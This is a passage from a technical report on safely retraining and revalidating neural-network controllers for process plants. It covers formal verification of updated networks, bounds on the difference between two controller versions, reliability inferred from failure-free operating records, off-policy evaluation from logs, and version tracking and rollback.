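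More recent research on reuse mostly concerns new questions about an unchanged network. The method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of ReLU cases found to be impossible, and makes verification up to 1.9 times faster. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that stored pieces of proof match new questions at widely varying rates, and that looking them up can take more time than it saves. Their own tool, which checks beforehand whether to attempt reuse, was on average only 1.13 times as fast as the earlier reuse method. For a controller with a hundred or so hidden units, proof time matters less than whether the new version still satisfies the safety property.

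### Retraining inside the proof

Pham and Sun address that second problem by bringing the old proof into the training. They store a certificate with the network, consisting of a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, which together establish the property. Retraining then has three additional steps:

1. The method draws a few inputs from the region that the property covers and labels them with the old network's answers, as extra training data.
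2. During training, it penalises any neuron that leaves its certified range on an input from that region.
3. After each round, it checks the certificate. If the certificate no longer holds and a fresh proof fails as well, the method shifts the biases of the offending neurons until their outputs fit.

For instance, if a neuron's weighted inputs add up to between 1 and 3 and its certificate allows 2 to 6, any bias from 1 to 3 works, and the method picks 2. If no bias fits, it widens the certified ranges as far as the property permits and tries again. All 102 properties survived this kind of retraining, compared with 47 under ordinary retraining. One collision-avoidance network needed the bias correction, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%.

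With newer methods, the safety proof is completed before retraining. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a range around each of the old weights and prove that every network with weights in those ranges meets a requirement. Engineers can then train with any data and any algorithm, as long as they clip each weight back into its range. If a weight's range is 0.75 to 0.85 and training pushes it to 0.92, they reset it to 0.85. Because the proof is done before the update, this would suit a change plan like the FDA's, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention as a possible use.

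The requirement in the experiments is average accuracy on a sample of old data. A controller could meet this requirement and still no longer respond properly to a rare upset. The calculated ranges also get looser with every layer, so retraining may barely be able to change the early layers of a deep network.

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) apply the idea to reinforcement learning and replace the average with a guarantee for each state. They list every state in which some action is unsafe, then compute a box of weights (a range for each weight) within which the policy picks a safe action in all those states. In one test, an agent learns to cross a 4×4 grid of ice with holes in it, then learns a second grid with the holes elsewhere. The table gives the results on the first grid after retraining on the second, averaged over ten seeds.

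| Retraining method | Dangerous states with a safe choice | Runs without an unsafe move |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 88% | 10% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% |
| Clipping to the certified box | 100% | 100% |

All three methods learned the second grid perfectly, so the guarantee did not reduce performance there. On an 8×8 grid, clipping slightly reduced performance on the new task.

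An engineer can list every dangerous state for a grid, but not for thirty continuous readings. The guarantee also applies to the old task. If the column's old reboiler has been scrapped, a proof that version B would still have run it safely is of limited use. The method is better suited to cases where the old conditions will return, such as a plant that alternates between two feeds.

### Repairing a controller without breaking the rest

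The proofs so far cover only the network. A proof that the pressure stays below 3.0 bar has to cover the closed loop, meaning the network and the plant together. The verifier starts from a set of initial states, computes every action the controller could take from them, then every state the plant could reach next, and repeats this for each step the proof covers.

In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) used such proofs to protect good behaviour during a repair. Their main example is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. They divided its starting positions and headings into 2,000 small regions. The original controller provably succeeded from every point in 141 regions and failed from at least one point in each of 896 others.

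The repair makes random changes to the weights. It keeps a change only if sampled runs from the protected regions all still succeed, and the verifier checks every region again at the end. The search repaired 730 regions with or without this protection, but 9 of the 141 proofs failed without it and none failed with it. In a second task, where a car has to climb out of a valley, protection prevented the loss of 29 of 366 verified regions but reduced the number of repaired regions from 189 to 123.

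The underwater vehicle's controller had two layers of 32 neurons. Verifying it took almost four minutes per region on average, or about 130 processor-hours for one pass over all 2,000 regions.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, leave the weights unchanged. Their controllers divide the input space into cells and take one fixed action in each. If the verifier finds a path to an unsafe state, the method traces it back to a point where another action would still avoid the danger, and changes the action in that cell. Every other cell keeps its action, much as in the humanoid-robot study by Li and colleagues, but here the proof covers all starting states rather than just recorded runs.

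For a simulated cruise control, this repair changed about 8% of the controllers' responses, while fine-tuning the same controllers until they passed verification changed about 97%. A controller for a simulated car completed 1,000 runs without a failure, but the verifier could not certify it. The proof succeeded after the repair changed 39 cells, which took 42 seconds. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether those cells contained real but rare failures or whether the verifier's ranges were too wide. A plant could use this method only if it had already chosen this kind of cell-based controller.

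### Bounding the difference between two versions

Another approach starts from what version A is known to do and proves that version B does nearly the same. An ordinary verifier is bad at this because it bounds each version's output separately. For example, a single unit might multiply a reading between 0 and 10 by 2.0 in version A and by 2.1 in version B. Its output ranges are 0 to 20 and 0 to 21, so from these ranges alone the two outputs could be 21 apart. But for any given reading, the two outputs differ by 0.1 times that reading, so they are never more than 1 apart.

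Differential verification tracks this difference through both networks, layer by layer, alongside the two separate ranges. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool for this called VeryDiff. It proved that two collision-avoidance networks agree within a set tolerance in 150 cases, compared with 121 for the best general verifier. For networks that read handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved agreement in 352 cases and the general verifier in 175. On the collision-avoidance cases that both solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster.

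In those tests, the second network was a copy of the first with some weights removed (pruned), and was sometimes trained further. Teuber and colleagues warn that the advantage may shrink as the two networks' weights become less similar. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), which extends VeryDiff to networks that compute on encrypted data, also recommends the approach for networks with the same architecture and similar weights. A plant that wants such a proof therefore has a reason to fine-tune version B from version A instead of training it from scratch.

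Tracking differences doesn't help with controllers that pick the action with the highest estimated value, as the Atari agents did. Teuber and colleagues found that it even slowed down the proof that two networks always choose the same option, and they argue that this limit applies to the approach in general.

### From different moves to different temperatures

Small differences between the two versions' moves can add up over time, so a proof that the moves differ by at most $e$ does not by itself bound the column's temperature. Whether the differences add up depends on how strongly version A pulls the column back to its target.

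Let $x_t$ be the state of the column at minute $t$ under version A and $z_t$ its state under version B, with the same starting point and the same disturbances. The function $F$ gives the next state from the current state, the controller's move and the disturbance $d$, and $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the two versions' policies. The argument needs three conditions:

$$|\pi_B(z)-\pi_A(z)|\le e$$

$$|F(z,\pi_A(z),d)-F(x,\pi_A(x),d)|\le r\,|z-x|\quad\text{with } r<1$$

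$$|F(z,u,d)-F(z,u',d)|\le b\,|u-u'|$$

The first limits the difference between the moves. The second requires version A's loop to shrink any gap between two states by the factor $r$ at every step. The third limits how much a difference in moves can change the next state.

Now suppose version A made a single move from version B's state $z_t$. By the third condition, the column would end up at most $be$ away from where version B really takes it. By the second, it would end up at most $r|z_t-x_t|$ away from version A's own next state. The gap $D_t=|z_t-x_t|$ therefore satisfies

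$$D_{t+1}\le r\,D_t+b\,e$$

It starts at zero, so it is at most $be$ after one step, $be(1+r)$ after two and $be(1+r+r^2)$ after three. The sum never exceeds

$$\frac{b\,e}{1-r}$$

In the small temperature model, 1% more steam warms the column by 0.5 °C in a minute, so $b=0.5$. Suppose version A removes a tenth of every deviation per minute, so $r=0.9$, and a differential verifier has proved that the two versions' moves never differ by more than $e=0.2$% of the steam range. The two temperatures then never differ by more than 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 1.0 °C. If version A provably stays 2.0 °C inside a limit, version B stays at least 1.0 °C inside it. The engineers could also work backwards from the 2.0 °C margin and accept any version B whose moves provably differ from version A's by less than 0.4%.

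The three conditions must hold everywhere within 1.0 °C of any path version A could take, since version B may go there. A real plant can break them, or the assumptions around them, in several ways:

| Assumption | How a plant can break it | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Moves differ by at most 0.2% | The engineers take the figure from logs, which omit rare states | The bound is too small by an unknown amount |
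| Version A's loop shrinks every gap | The steam valve is fully open and can't respond | Gaps stop shrinking and there is no bound |
| 1% of steam has at most a 0.5 °C effect | The effect is 0.6 °C with some feeds | The bound grows to 1.2 °C if $r$ stays the same |
| The model matches the column | The column departs from the model by 0.1 °C a minute | The bound doubles and uses up the whole margin |
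| Version A's proof applies to today's plant | The plant has replaced the reboiler | Nobody has proved the 2.0 °C margin |

Delays also break the second condition. If an analyser reports only every ten minutes, version A cannot correct a purity error before the next report, so the gap doesn't shrink in every one-minute step. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) gives a way to prove that a loop with a neural controller shrinks the gap throughout a chosen region. It measures the gap with a weighted distance that a second network learns, so a loop can pass even if the ordinary distance grows for a while. Engineers would then have to express $b$, $e$ and the margin in that distance too.

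The most tempting mistake is to take $e$ from shadow-mode logs. In the shadow-mode example with the unstable version B, $r$ was 0.5 and the logs rarely showed a disagreement above 1% of the steam range. With $e=1$, the formula gives a bound of only 1 °C. But version B's moves differed from version A's by 3.2% for every degree of deviation, so over a region of ±5 °C the true $e$ is 16. That gives a bound of 16 °C, which is far outside the region, so a verifier would correctly have found no guarantee.

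Good updates can also fail this test. If version B requests 5% less steam for the same readings because the new reboiler is cleaner, the formula gives a bound of 25 °C on the temperature difference, which is too large to show whether version B is safe. The engineers could first scale down version A's steam flow for the new reboiler, prove the margin for that corrected version, and compare version B with it.

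### What a plant could prove today

A closed-loop proof has to cover the plant as well as the network, and the plant's size is the bigger obstacle. Pham and Sun's networks ranged from 139 to about 4,600 neurons, and a version B with two hidden layers of 64 units falls near the bottom of that range. But Lu and colleagues' underwater vehicle has only four state variables and their car has two, while a distillation column has a temperature and a composition on each of dozens of trays. Kresse and colleagues call larger systems the most important remaining challenge.

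The verifier needs a model of the plant that lets it follow whole sets of states. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on faster verification of control loops, defines the problem using the initial states, equations for the plant's behaviour, the permitted disturbances, a number of time steps and the unsafe states at each step. A plant's detailed simulator computes only one run at a time, so someone would have to derive simpler equations from it, with a proven limit on their error. The proof would then have the same weakness as a regression gate, because it would hold only if the model matches the plant.

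Some requirements can't be written as limits on a state or a move, so a plant needs trials, statistical tests or people's judgement to check them. Lower steam use over a year, for example, depends on which feeds arrive and how often, and there is no formula for an operator's ability to follow what the controller is doing.

None of these works reports a process plant that relies on such a proof. Their examples are aircraft, vehicles, image classifiers and grid games.

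Rules about the network alone are more realistic to prove, because they need no model of the column. One example is the 30% steam limit above 2.9 bar. A proof of that rule would still hold after a new reboiler was installed, although 30% might no longer be the right number. But engineers can enforce such a simple rule with a few lines of logic outside the network, like the mask on the Darmstadt controller, and that logic still applies after any retraining, with no proof needed.

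A verifier is more useful for a rule about how sharply the controller reacts. In the small temperature model, the loop is stable if the steam flow falls by more than 0% but less than 4% of its range for every degree the column warms. With a reboiler that delivers 30% more heat, the upper limit is about 3.1%. An engineer can get that number from a step test and use the verifier to check that version B's response stays below it for every reading in the normal range. The unstable version B, whose response was 4.2% per degree, would have failed this check before it reached shadow mode.

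## How much does the old version's operating record say about the new one?

An operating record comes from the real process, so unlike a simulation or a proof, it doesn't depend on a model of the plant. Operators who have run version A for years without trouble will want to use that record as some of the evidence when they test version B. The record can't be stronger evidence for version B than it is for version A.

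### What failure-free hours show

Suppose a controller fails independently at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ failures per hour. Divide $T$ hours into $N$ short intervals. The chance of a failure in each is about $\lambda T/N$, so the chance of none at all is $(1-\lambda T/N)^N$, which approaches $e^{-\lambda T}$ as the intervals shrink. The 95% upper bound is the rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

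$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

The bound is the highest rate still plausible after a clean run of that length, so the true rate may be far lower.

The 35-day trial on the butadiene column in Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours, so its bound is one failure in 280 hours, or 12 days. Four years of operation, about 35,000 hours, gives a bound of one failure in about 11,700 hours, or 16 months. Version B would also need four years without a failure to reach that bound. A two-week trial without a failure would give it a bound of one failure in just under five days.

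Both figures rely on the operator's own report that nothing failed. For the trial, that report covers manual takeovers and off-spec product, but for the four years it covers only problems with the model. If the company had overlooked one failure in the four years, the bound would be $4.74/T$, or about one failure every ten months. The four years also cover more than one version of the model.

Changing conditions strain the assumption of a constant rate. The trial took place in January and February, and a controller that fails only in hot weather would have passed it. On the invented column, the same calculation gives very different bounds for different parts of version A's record:

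| Part of the record | Amount without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Two years with the old reboiler | 17,500 hours | One failure in 8 months |
| Eight weeks with the new reboiler | 1,344 hours | One failure in 19 days |
| Losses of cooling water in the two years | 4 events | Failure in 53% of such events |

The last row sets the chance of four successes in a row, $(1-p)^4$, equal to 0.05. From two years of operation, the engineers can infer little about how often version A fails in the upset that worries them most.

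The hours may also be less independent than the formula assumes. If the feed stays the same for a month, that month is closer to one test than to 720. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied this for systems that act only on demand, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In the extreme case, a system either passes every test or fails every one. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands then has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests, so passes after the first add no evidence.

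Salako and Zhao calculated how confident an assessor can be after giving a 5% probability to clustering of this kind and assuming the worst about its form. Confidence first rises with each clean test, almost as fast as it would if the test results were independent. It then peaks and eventually falls towards zero, because a very long clean run starts to look like a sign that the tests are too easy or that nobody is detecting the failures. On the column, a frozen purity analyser would produce such a record.

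### What a replacement inherits

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Version B has different weights and a different reboiler, so under that rule the old version's record doesn't count as evidence for it. Salako and colleagues think the rule could reasonably be called too strict. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record should count as some evidence.

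Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much it can count. They measure reliability as the probability of failure per demand, where a demand is an event that the system has to handle, such as a loss of cooling water. The calculation needs three inputs:

1. The engineers state a limit $p_A$ on version A's failure probability, and their doubt $\alpha$ that version A meets it.
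2. They state their confidence $c$ that version B is no worse than version A.
3. They count the demands $n$ that version B has handled without failure. These must be a random sample of the demands it will face in service.

These inputs do not determine a full probability distribution, so Littlewood and colleagues consider every distribution that fits them and report the worst result. The probability that version A meets its limit and version B is no worse is at least $c-\alpha$. In the worst case, version B then fails exactly as often as the limit allows. With the remaining probability, $1-c+\alpha$, it could have any failure probability $z$. After $n$ clean demands, Bayes' rule gives an expected failure probability of

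$$\frac{(c-\alpha)\,p_A(1-p_A)^n+(1-c+\alpha)\,z(1-z)^n}{(c-\alpha)(1-p_A)^n+(1-c+\alpha)(1-z)^n}$$

and the worst case is the $z$ that makes this largest.

In one of the paper's numerical cases, $p_A$ is 0.001, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $c$ is 0.9. Before any test, the worst $z$ is 1, a system that always fails, and the formula gives 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.111. Ten demands without a failure rule out such a system, but one that fails about one time in ten can still get through them by luck. The worst $z$ is now 0.096, and the result drops to 0.0051. The table adds two higher levels of confidence.

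| Clean demands handled by version B | $c=0.9$ | $c=0.99$ | $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |

A high $c$ greatly reduces the testing needed at first, but makes almost no difference after 1,000 demands. The result never falls below 0.001, however many tests version B passes, because the engineers have claimed nothing better for version A. They could remove this floor by assigning some probability to version A never failing. If they set that probability to 50% and $c=0.9$, the result falls to 0.000037 after 10,000 demands without a failure. Such a belief can be reasonable for a simple shutdown system, but few engineers would defend it for a neural network.

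The column's record is far too small to supply even the first input. The plant would need about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident, from experience alone, that version A fails in less than one demand in 1,000. It has had only four demands, each a loss of cooling water. The rest would have to be simulated, and any errors in the simulator would affect the results.

Engineers may also find $c=0.9$ hard to justify. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has quantified this belief, although regulators use it informally. For example, French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. In the robot study by Zhang and colleagues, the check rejected 5 of 12 candidates in simulation. If a plant set $c=7/12$ from that result, ten demands without a failure would leave the worst-case figure at 0.022, four times as high as with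 $c=0.9$.

#### Why version A's track record is a poor starting point for version B

Littlewood and colleagues prove that an engineer who is certain version B is no worse than version A will still be too optimistic about B if the engineer applies existing beliefs about A to B and updates them with B's test results.

Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that version A fails in 0.1% of demands and a 0.1 probability that it fails in half of them. If the engineer assumes the same of version B, ten demands on version B without a failure practically rule out the bad case, and its expected failure probability is 0.0011. Now suppose that version B would fail in only 10% of demands in the bad case, which makes it at least as reliable as version A in both cases. A controller that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten tests, so the bad case remains plausible and the expected failure probability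 after the same ten successes is 0.0047. This figure is higher because the improvement makes the bad case harder to detect by testing.

### "Proven in use" and confidence in improvement

Littlewood and colleagues assume that the old and new systems work in the same environment. Their mathematics also covers the reverse case, in which an unchanged system moves to an environment believed to be no more demanding. Their example is the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which engineers reused on Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding. Version A was in a similar position when the column restarted with a new reboiler, but version B changes both the system and the environment.

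Salako and colleagues (2021) treat both kinds of change as one problem, which they call confidence in improvement. This includes "proven in use" arguments, where good service in one place supports a claim about another. They calculate the confidence that the new system meets a required limit, rather than an expected failure probability.

One of their examples is an autonomous vehicle that has driven in one city and will move to a second. The company wants 95% confidence of less than one fatal event per 100 million miles. It is already 90% confident that the vehicle is 100 times better than that in each city. Suppose it is also 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous than the first. Their formula then gives these requirements:

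| Safe miles in the first city | Safe miles needed in the second city |
|---|---|
| Not considered, second city assessed alone | 75 million |
| 1 | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

A good record in the first city can cut the requirement by more than three quarters. A very short one raises it slightly, because the stated beliefs allow for a vehicle that always fails in the first city but is excellent in the second. One safe mile rules out that combination, which removes some of the confidence in the vehicle's performance in the second city.

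The rise at the bottom of the table occurs because the beliefs also allow a combination in which the vehicle is almost perfect in the first city and just misses the target in the second. A longer record in the first city gives this combination more weight. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to it, since experience rarely supports such a belief, and they advise looking for further evidence to rule it out. The combination is less absurd for a retrained controller, because catastrophic forgetting can make the new version worse where version A's record is best.

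The strength of the argument therefore depends on why anyone believes that the new system is no worse. Salako and colleagues give six examples, and three of them have close counterparts on the column:

- Adding an independent safety monitor gives the strongest argument, because the new system should then fail only where the old one did. The engineers could keep version A frozen and add an outside rule that cuts the steam near the trip point.
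- Fixing a known defect is weaker, since fixes sometimes introduce new faults. Engineers can base their confidence on how often similar fixes have made things worse.
- A better development process shows only that its products are better on average. This is the usual case for retraining on newer data, and another random seed could have produced a worse controller from the same process.

### Scoring version B on version A's logs

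Version A's logs record every reading, every move and what happened next, so engineers may be able to use them to estimate how version B would have performed. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, and it works well if version A sometimes chose its moves at random.

Suppose version A, in a certain state, held the steam steady 80% of the time and cut it 20% of the time. In 1,000 visits to that state, it held 800 times and purity stayed in specification 720 times. It cut 200 times, and purity stayed in specification 190 times. Version B would cut 90% of the time. The standard method weights each logged result by version B's probability of that move divided by version A's, which is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for holding and 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for cutting. The estimate for version B is

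$$\frac{0.125\times720+4.5\times190}{1000}=0.945$$

so purity would stay in specification about 94.5% of the time, and nobody had to run version B to find out.

If version A always holds the steam in this state, the logs contain no cuts, and the weight for cutting is 0.9 divided by zero. An engineer who leaves the cuts out gets an estimated success rate of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, because the method then counts every move that version A never made as a failure. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) derive this bias, which equals the whole value of the missing choices, for systems that rank products or videos.

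Weighting the old version's logs fails completely when both controllers are deterministic, as frozen plant controllers usually are. The logs contain the new version's action only where the two controllers agree, but the plant needs evidence about the moments where they disagree. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) describes weighting in this situation as "unidentified rather than merely noisy", so more of the same logs would not help. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) likewise treats fully deterministic logs as a harder problem than logs that lack only some of the new policy's actions.

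Tanaka and colleagues avoid the problem by using randomness from outside the controller. Even if a website always shows the same ranking, its users click on different items, and those clicks give some information about rankings the site never showed. A steam valve doesn't add this kind of randomness, because it moves to the position the controller sets.

When a controller chooses between a few fixed options, its operating record still contains some information about the effects of switching, but only near the switching point. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses cases close to the boundary between two actions. If the Darmstadt policy started an engine at a buffer temperature of 59.9 °C but not at 60.1 °C, engineers could compare what followed in the two cases, because the plant was in nearly the same state. They would learn little from this comparison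 about starting the engine at 70 °C.

An engineer can also fit a model to the logs and use it to predict what version B's moves would have done. Where the logs lack evidence, the predictions depend on the model's assumptions, and a model fitted to logs recorded under feedback can get even the sign of the steam's effect wrong.

#### Making the next set of logs more useful

The plant can prepare for its next update by adding some randomness to the controller's actions now. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that when nothing is known about the future policy, choosing every action equally often gives the best worst-case logs. On the column this would mean random steam flows, which no plant would accept. But the engineers know that version B will probably stay close to version A in ordinary running, so small random offsets are enough.

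For example, version A could randomly add −1%, 0 or +1% of the steam range to its steam request and record which it used. If version B would request 1% of the range less than A in some states, about a third of the logged visits to those states would include that lower request.

Long sequences are harder to match than single moves. If version A had an 80% chance of making version B's choice each minute, the two would match for a full hour about once in 650,000 hours, or 75 years. The engineers should therefore hold each offset for as long as the column takes to respond, perhaps half an hour, instead of drawing a new one every minute. Even then, they would learn only about small changes in ordinary running, not about the large steam cut that a loss of cooling water requires.

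### Keeping the old choice where data are thin

Since the logs support some changes and not others, engineers can restrict training to the supported ones. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) does this by counting how often each pair of state and action occurs in the old policy's data. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the old one. Training can redistribute only the remaining probability among the other actions.

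Here is how that works for one state with 1,000 visits and a threshold of 50:

| Action | Old policy | Visits | Average score in the logs | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold steam | 70% | 700 | 10 | 0% |
| Cut steam | 28% | 280 | 12 | 98% |
| Raise steam | 2% | 20 | 15 | 2% |

Ordinary training would produce a controller that always raises the steam, based on 20 results that may have been lucky. With the count rule, the controller still raises the steam 2% of the time and takes the better of the two well-tested actions the other 98%.

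Laroche and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 squares, where the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times with fresh data. Ordinary training beat the old policy on average. In the worst 1% of runs, however, it produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from large datasets, because the old policy had tried some actions only once or twice. With a high enough threshold, the count rule matched or beat the old policy even in the worst 1% of runs.

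In a simulated helicopter task, an ordinary deep-learning method trained on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps did worse than the old policy on average. The version with the count rule did better on average, and also in the worst 10% of runs once the threshold reached 8.

The method comes with a proof that the new policy is, with probability $1-\delta$, worse than the old one by at most

$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

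where $N$ is the threshold, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. For the 25-square grid with four actions, $\gamma=0.95$, $V_{\max}=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, a maximum loss of 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million visits. The experiments used thresholds of around 5 to 20. The count rule protected the old performance there, but the proof did not guarantee it.

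Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) similarly found, in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, that the proven bounds become useful only with "huge amounts of data". Two of the four researchers work at Siemens, and the paper names gas turbine control as a possible use. A softer version of the method limits changes in poorly tested actions instead of forbidding them. The researchers showed that the published safety proof for this version relies on an assumption that does not hold in general, and they developed a corrected version with a valid proof.

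#### Tests on more realistic problems

In *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vannella, Iakovidis and colleagues (2020) applied the count rule to mobile-phone antennas. The controller tilts each antenna up, down or not at all, trading coverage against capacity. In a simulated city network with 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users, they report a policy that was safe and better than the old one. The industrial task is realistic, but the result comes from simulation. Operators had so far kept such controllers off live networks because they feared poor service.

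Recent work in process control also tries to stay near the data, but without using counts. *HOFLON* (2025), which covers plant start-ups and changes of product grade, learns from past runs which actions lead to good results and which lie within the range of past operation. While the plant runs, it balances these two criteria with the need for smooth valve movements. Policies trained on historical data can act unsafely where those data are sparse, so *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) adds a layer that corrects actions that might make the process unstable.

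Other work aims to reduce the amount of data the guarantee needs. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in the problem, while *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines safe improvement with a shield that blocks unsafe actions.

#### What the count rule does with a deterministic version A

If version A always makes the same move in a given state, every other move has a count of zero. The rule then copies version A's probability for those moves, which is also zero, so training can only return version A. This is sensible because the logs contain no evidence for any change. The old policies in the experiments by Laroche and colleagues were all random to some degree, which is why the method could improve on them.

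Logs from the years before version A may be more useful for training than version A's own logs. Different operators ran the column differently, so the older logs contain several responses to similar situations. The operators' reasons for choosing each response can still bias comparisons between those responses.

### When the record can shorten revalidation

Version A's record supports a shorter revalidation to the extent that the new version is guaranteed to act as version A did on the same equipment. A frozen version A with an added steam rule comes closest to meeting this condition. The engineers can run the rule over the eight weeks of logs from the new reboiler and find the hours in which it would have acted. The other hours still count as evidence for the new version, so the engineers can concentrate their tests on the situations that trigger the rule.

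A retrained network almost never makes exactly the same moves as the old one. The old version's record can then count only if there is a proven limit on how much the temperatures under the two versions can differ, or good evidence for the value of $c$. A plant with twenty earlier updates from the same recipe, nineteen of which turned out no worse than their predecessors, could defend a $c$ of about 0.9 and skip some of the early tests. A plant making its first update has no such history to base $c$ on.

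Version A's record does not justify less testing of version B for upsets that version A rarely or never met, or for equipment that has since changed. Most of what the engineers need to know about version B falls into these two categories. Version A ran well for two years with the old reboiler, and its eight weeks with the new one probably included no loss of cooling water. The plant can still use the two-year record to set version B's targets for purity and trips, and to supply upsets for the regression suite.

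## How do vendors and plants track versions and roll back a bad update?

Plant staff still need to know exactly what version A was to use its record or to restore it if version B turns out badly. Version A includes the network weights, the code that prepares its inputs, the tags it reads, the limits on its moves, and any settings that operators have changed since it went live.

### What to store with each version

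| Item | On the column | What the plant needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and network shape | Two hidden layers of 64 units | Running the version again |
| Input scaling | Average and spread of each tag in the training data | Running it again |
| Tag mapping | Input 7 is the bottom temperature in °C | Running it again |
| Limits and runtime software | Highest steam flow; the program that executes the network | Running it again |
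| Training data | A copy of the cleaned logs | Finding out why it behaves as it does |
| Training code, hyperparameters and seed | Learning rate, penalty for impure product | The same |
| Simulator version | Model with the fouled reboiler | Repeating its tests |
| Test results | 196 of 200 scenarios passed, with margins | Judging whether it is still fit to run |
| Approval | Who approved it, and for which equipment and limits | The same |

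The version record should include a copy of the training data itself, because a saved database query can return different numbers a year later if the historian has compressed the old readings or someone has corrected them. Without that copy, a stored random seed is of little use for reproducing the training run.

Many changes to a learned controller happen outside its neural network. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller from Google and DeepMind that ran the chillers, pumps and cooling towers at two large facilities, in trials with the building-systems company Trane. A single "facility configuration" specified its sensors, actions, objective and constraints. During the trials, the team relaxed some of the constraints and several times changed the software that turned the controller's outputs into equipment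 commands. Saving only the networks would therefore not have been enough to recreate the controller used in a particular week.

According to Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production*, operators can also update a controller's constraints and its move limits from the control room, and engineers can change its priorities. The controller that appliedAI describes lets operators adjust the reward function after training. These changes alter what the controller does without producing a new version number, so the log should include the time and value of each one.

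A written description can also be wrong. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, studied versioning and rollback for learned skills on simulated robot arms. The project's notes described four modules, one for each phase of a task, such as grasping or lifting, but the code showed that all four had trained on the whole task and differed only in their labels. A plant can reduce this risk by generating its version records automatically from the files the controller loads.

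### Right weights, wrong scaling

Networks usually train on scaled inputs, since raw tags can differ in size by a factor of a thousand. A common method subtracts the average $m$ of a tag in the training data and divides by its standard deviation $s$. For the column temperature $T$:

$$z=\frac{T-m}{s}$$

Suppose version A's training data had a mean temperature of $m=80.0$ °C and a standard deviation of $s=2.0$ °C. Its network learned to change the steam flow by $u=-2z$ percent of its range, where $z=(T-m)/s$, so it cuts steam by 1% for every degree above 80 °C. Version B was trained on eight weeks of steadier, slightly warmer data, with $m=80.5$ and $s=0.4$. Version B performs worse than hoped, so an engineer restores version A's weights but forgets to restore its separate scaling file. With version B's scaling still in place, the steam change is $-2(T-80.5)/0.4=-5(T-80.5)$, a cut of 5% for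 every degree above 80.5 °C.

| Column temperature | Steam change by version A | Steam change with version B's scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 79 °C | +1.0% | +7.5% |
| 80 °C | 0 | +2.5% |
| 81 °C | −1.0% | −2.5% |
| 82 °C | −2.0% | −7.5% |

The restored controller steers toward the wrong temperature and reacts five times as strongly. In the small temperature model, version A halves each deviation within a minute. With the wrong scaling, it multiplies the deviation by $1-0.5\times5=-1.5$, so the swings grow by half every minute.

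A plant can catch this error by storing a few hundred raw readings with the moves that version A computed from them. After every restoration, it reruns the readings through the whole calculation, from the raw tags to the final steam request, and compares the results with the stored moves. One reading isn't enough, because the two controllers give the same output at about 80.6 °C. Comparing the weights file with the archived copy would not reveal the error, because the weights are correct.

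Mistakes of this kind do occur. Luo and colleagues found sensors that reported in different units from the constants in the constraints.

### What vendors document, and what they only advertise

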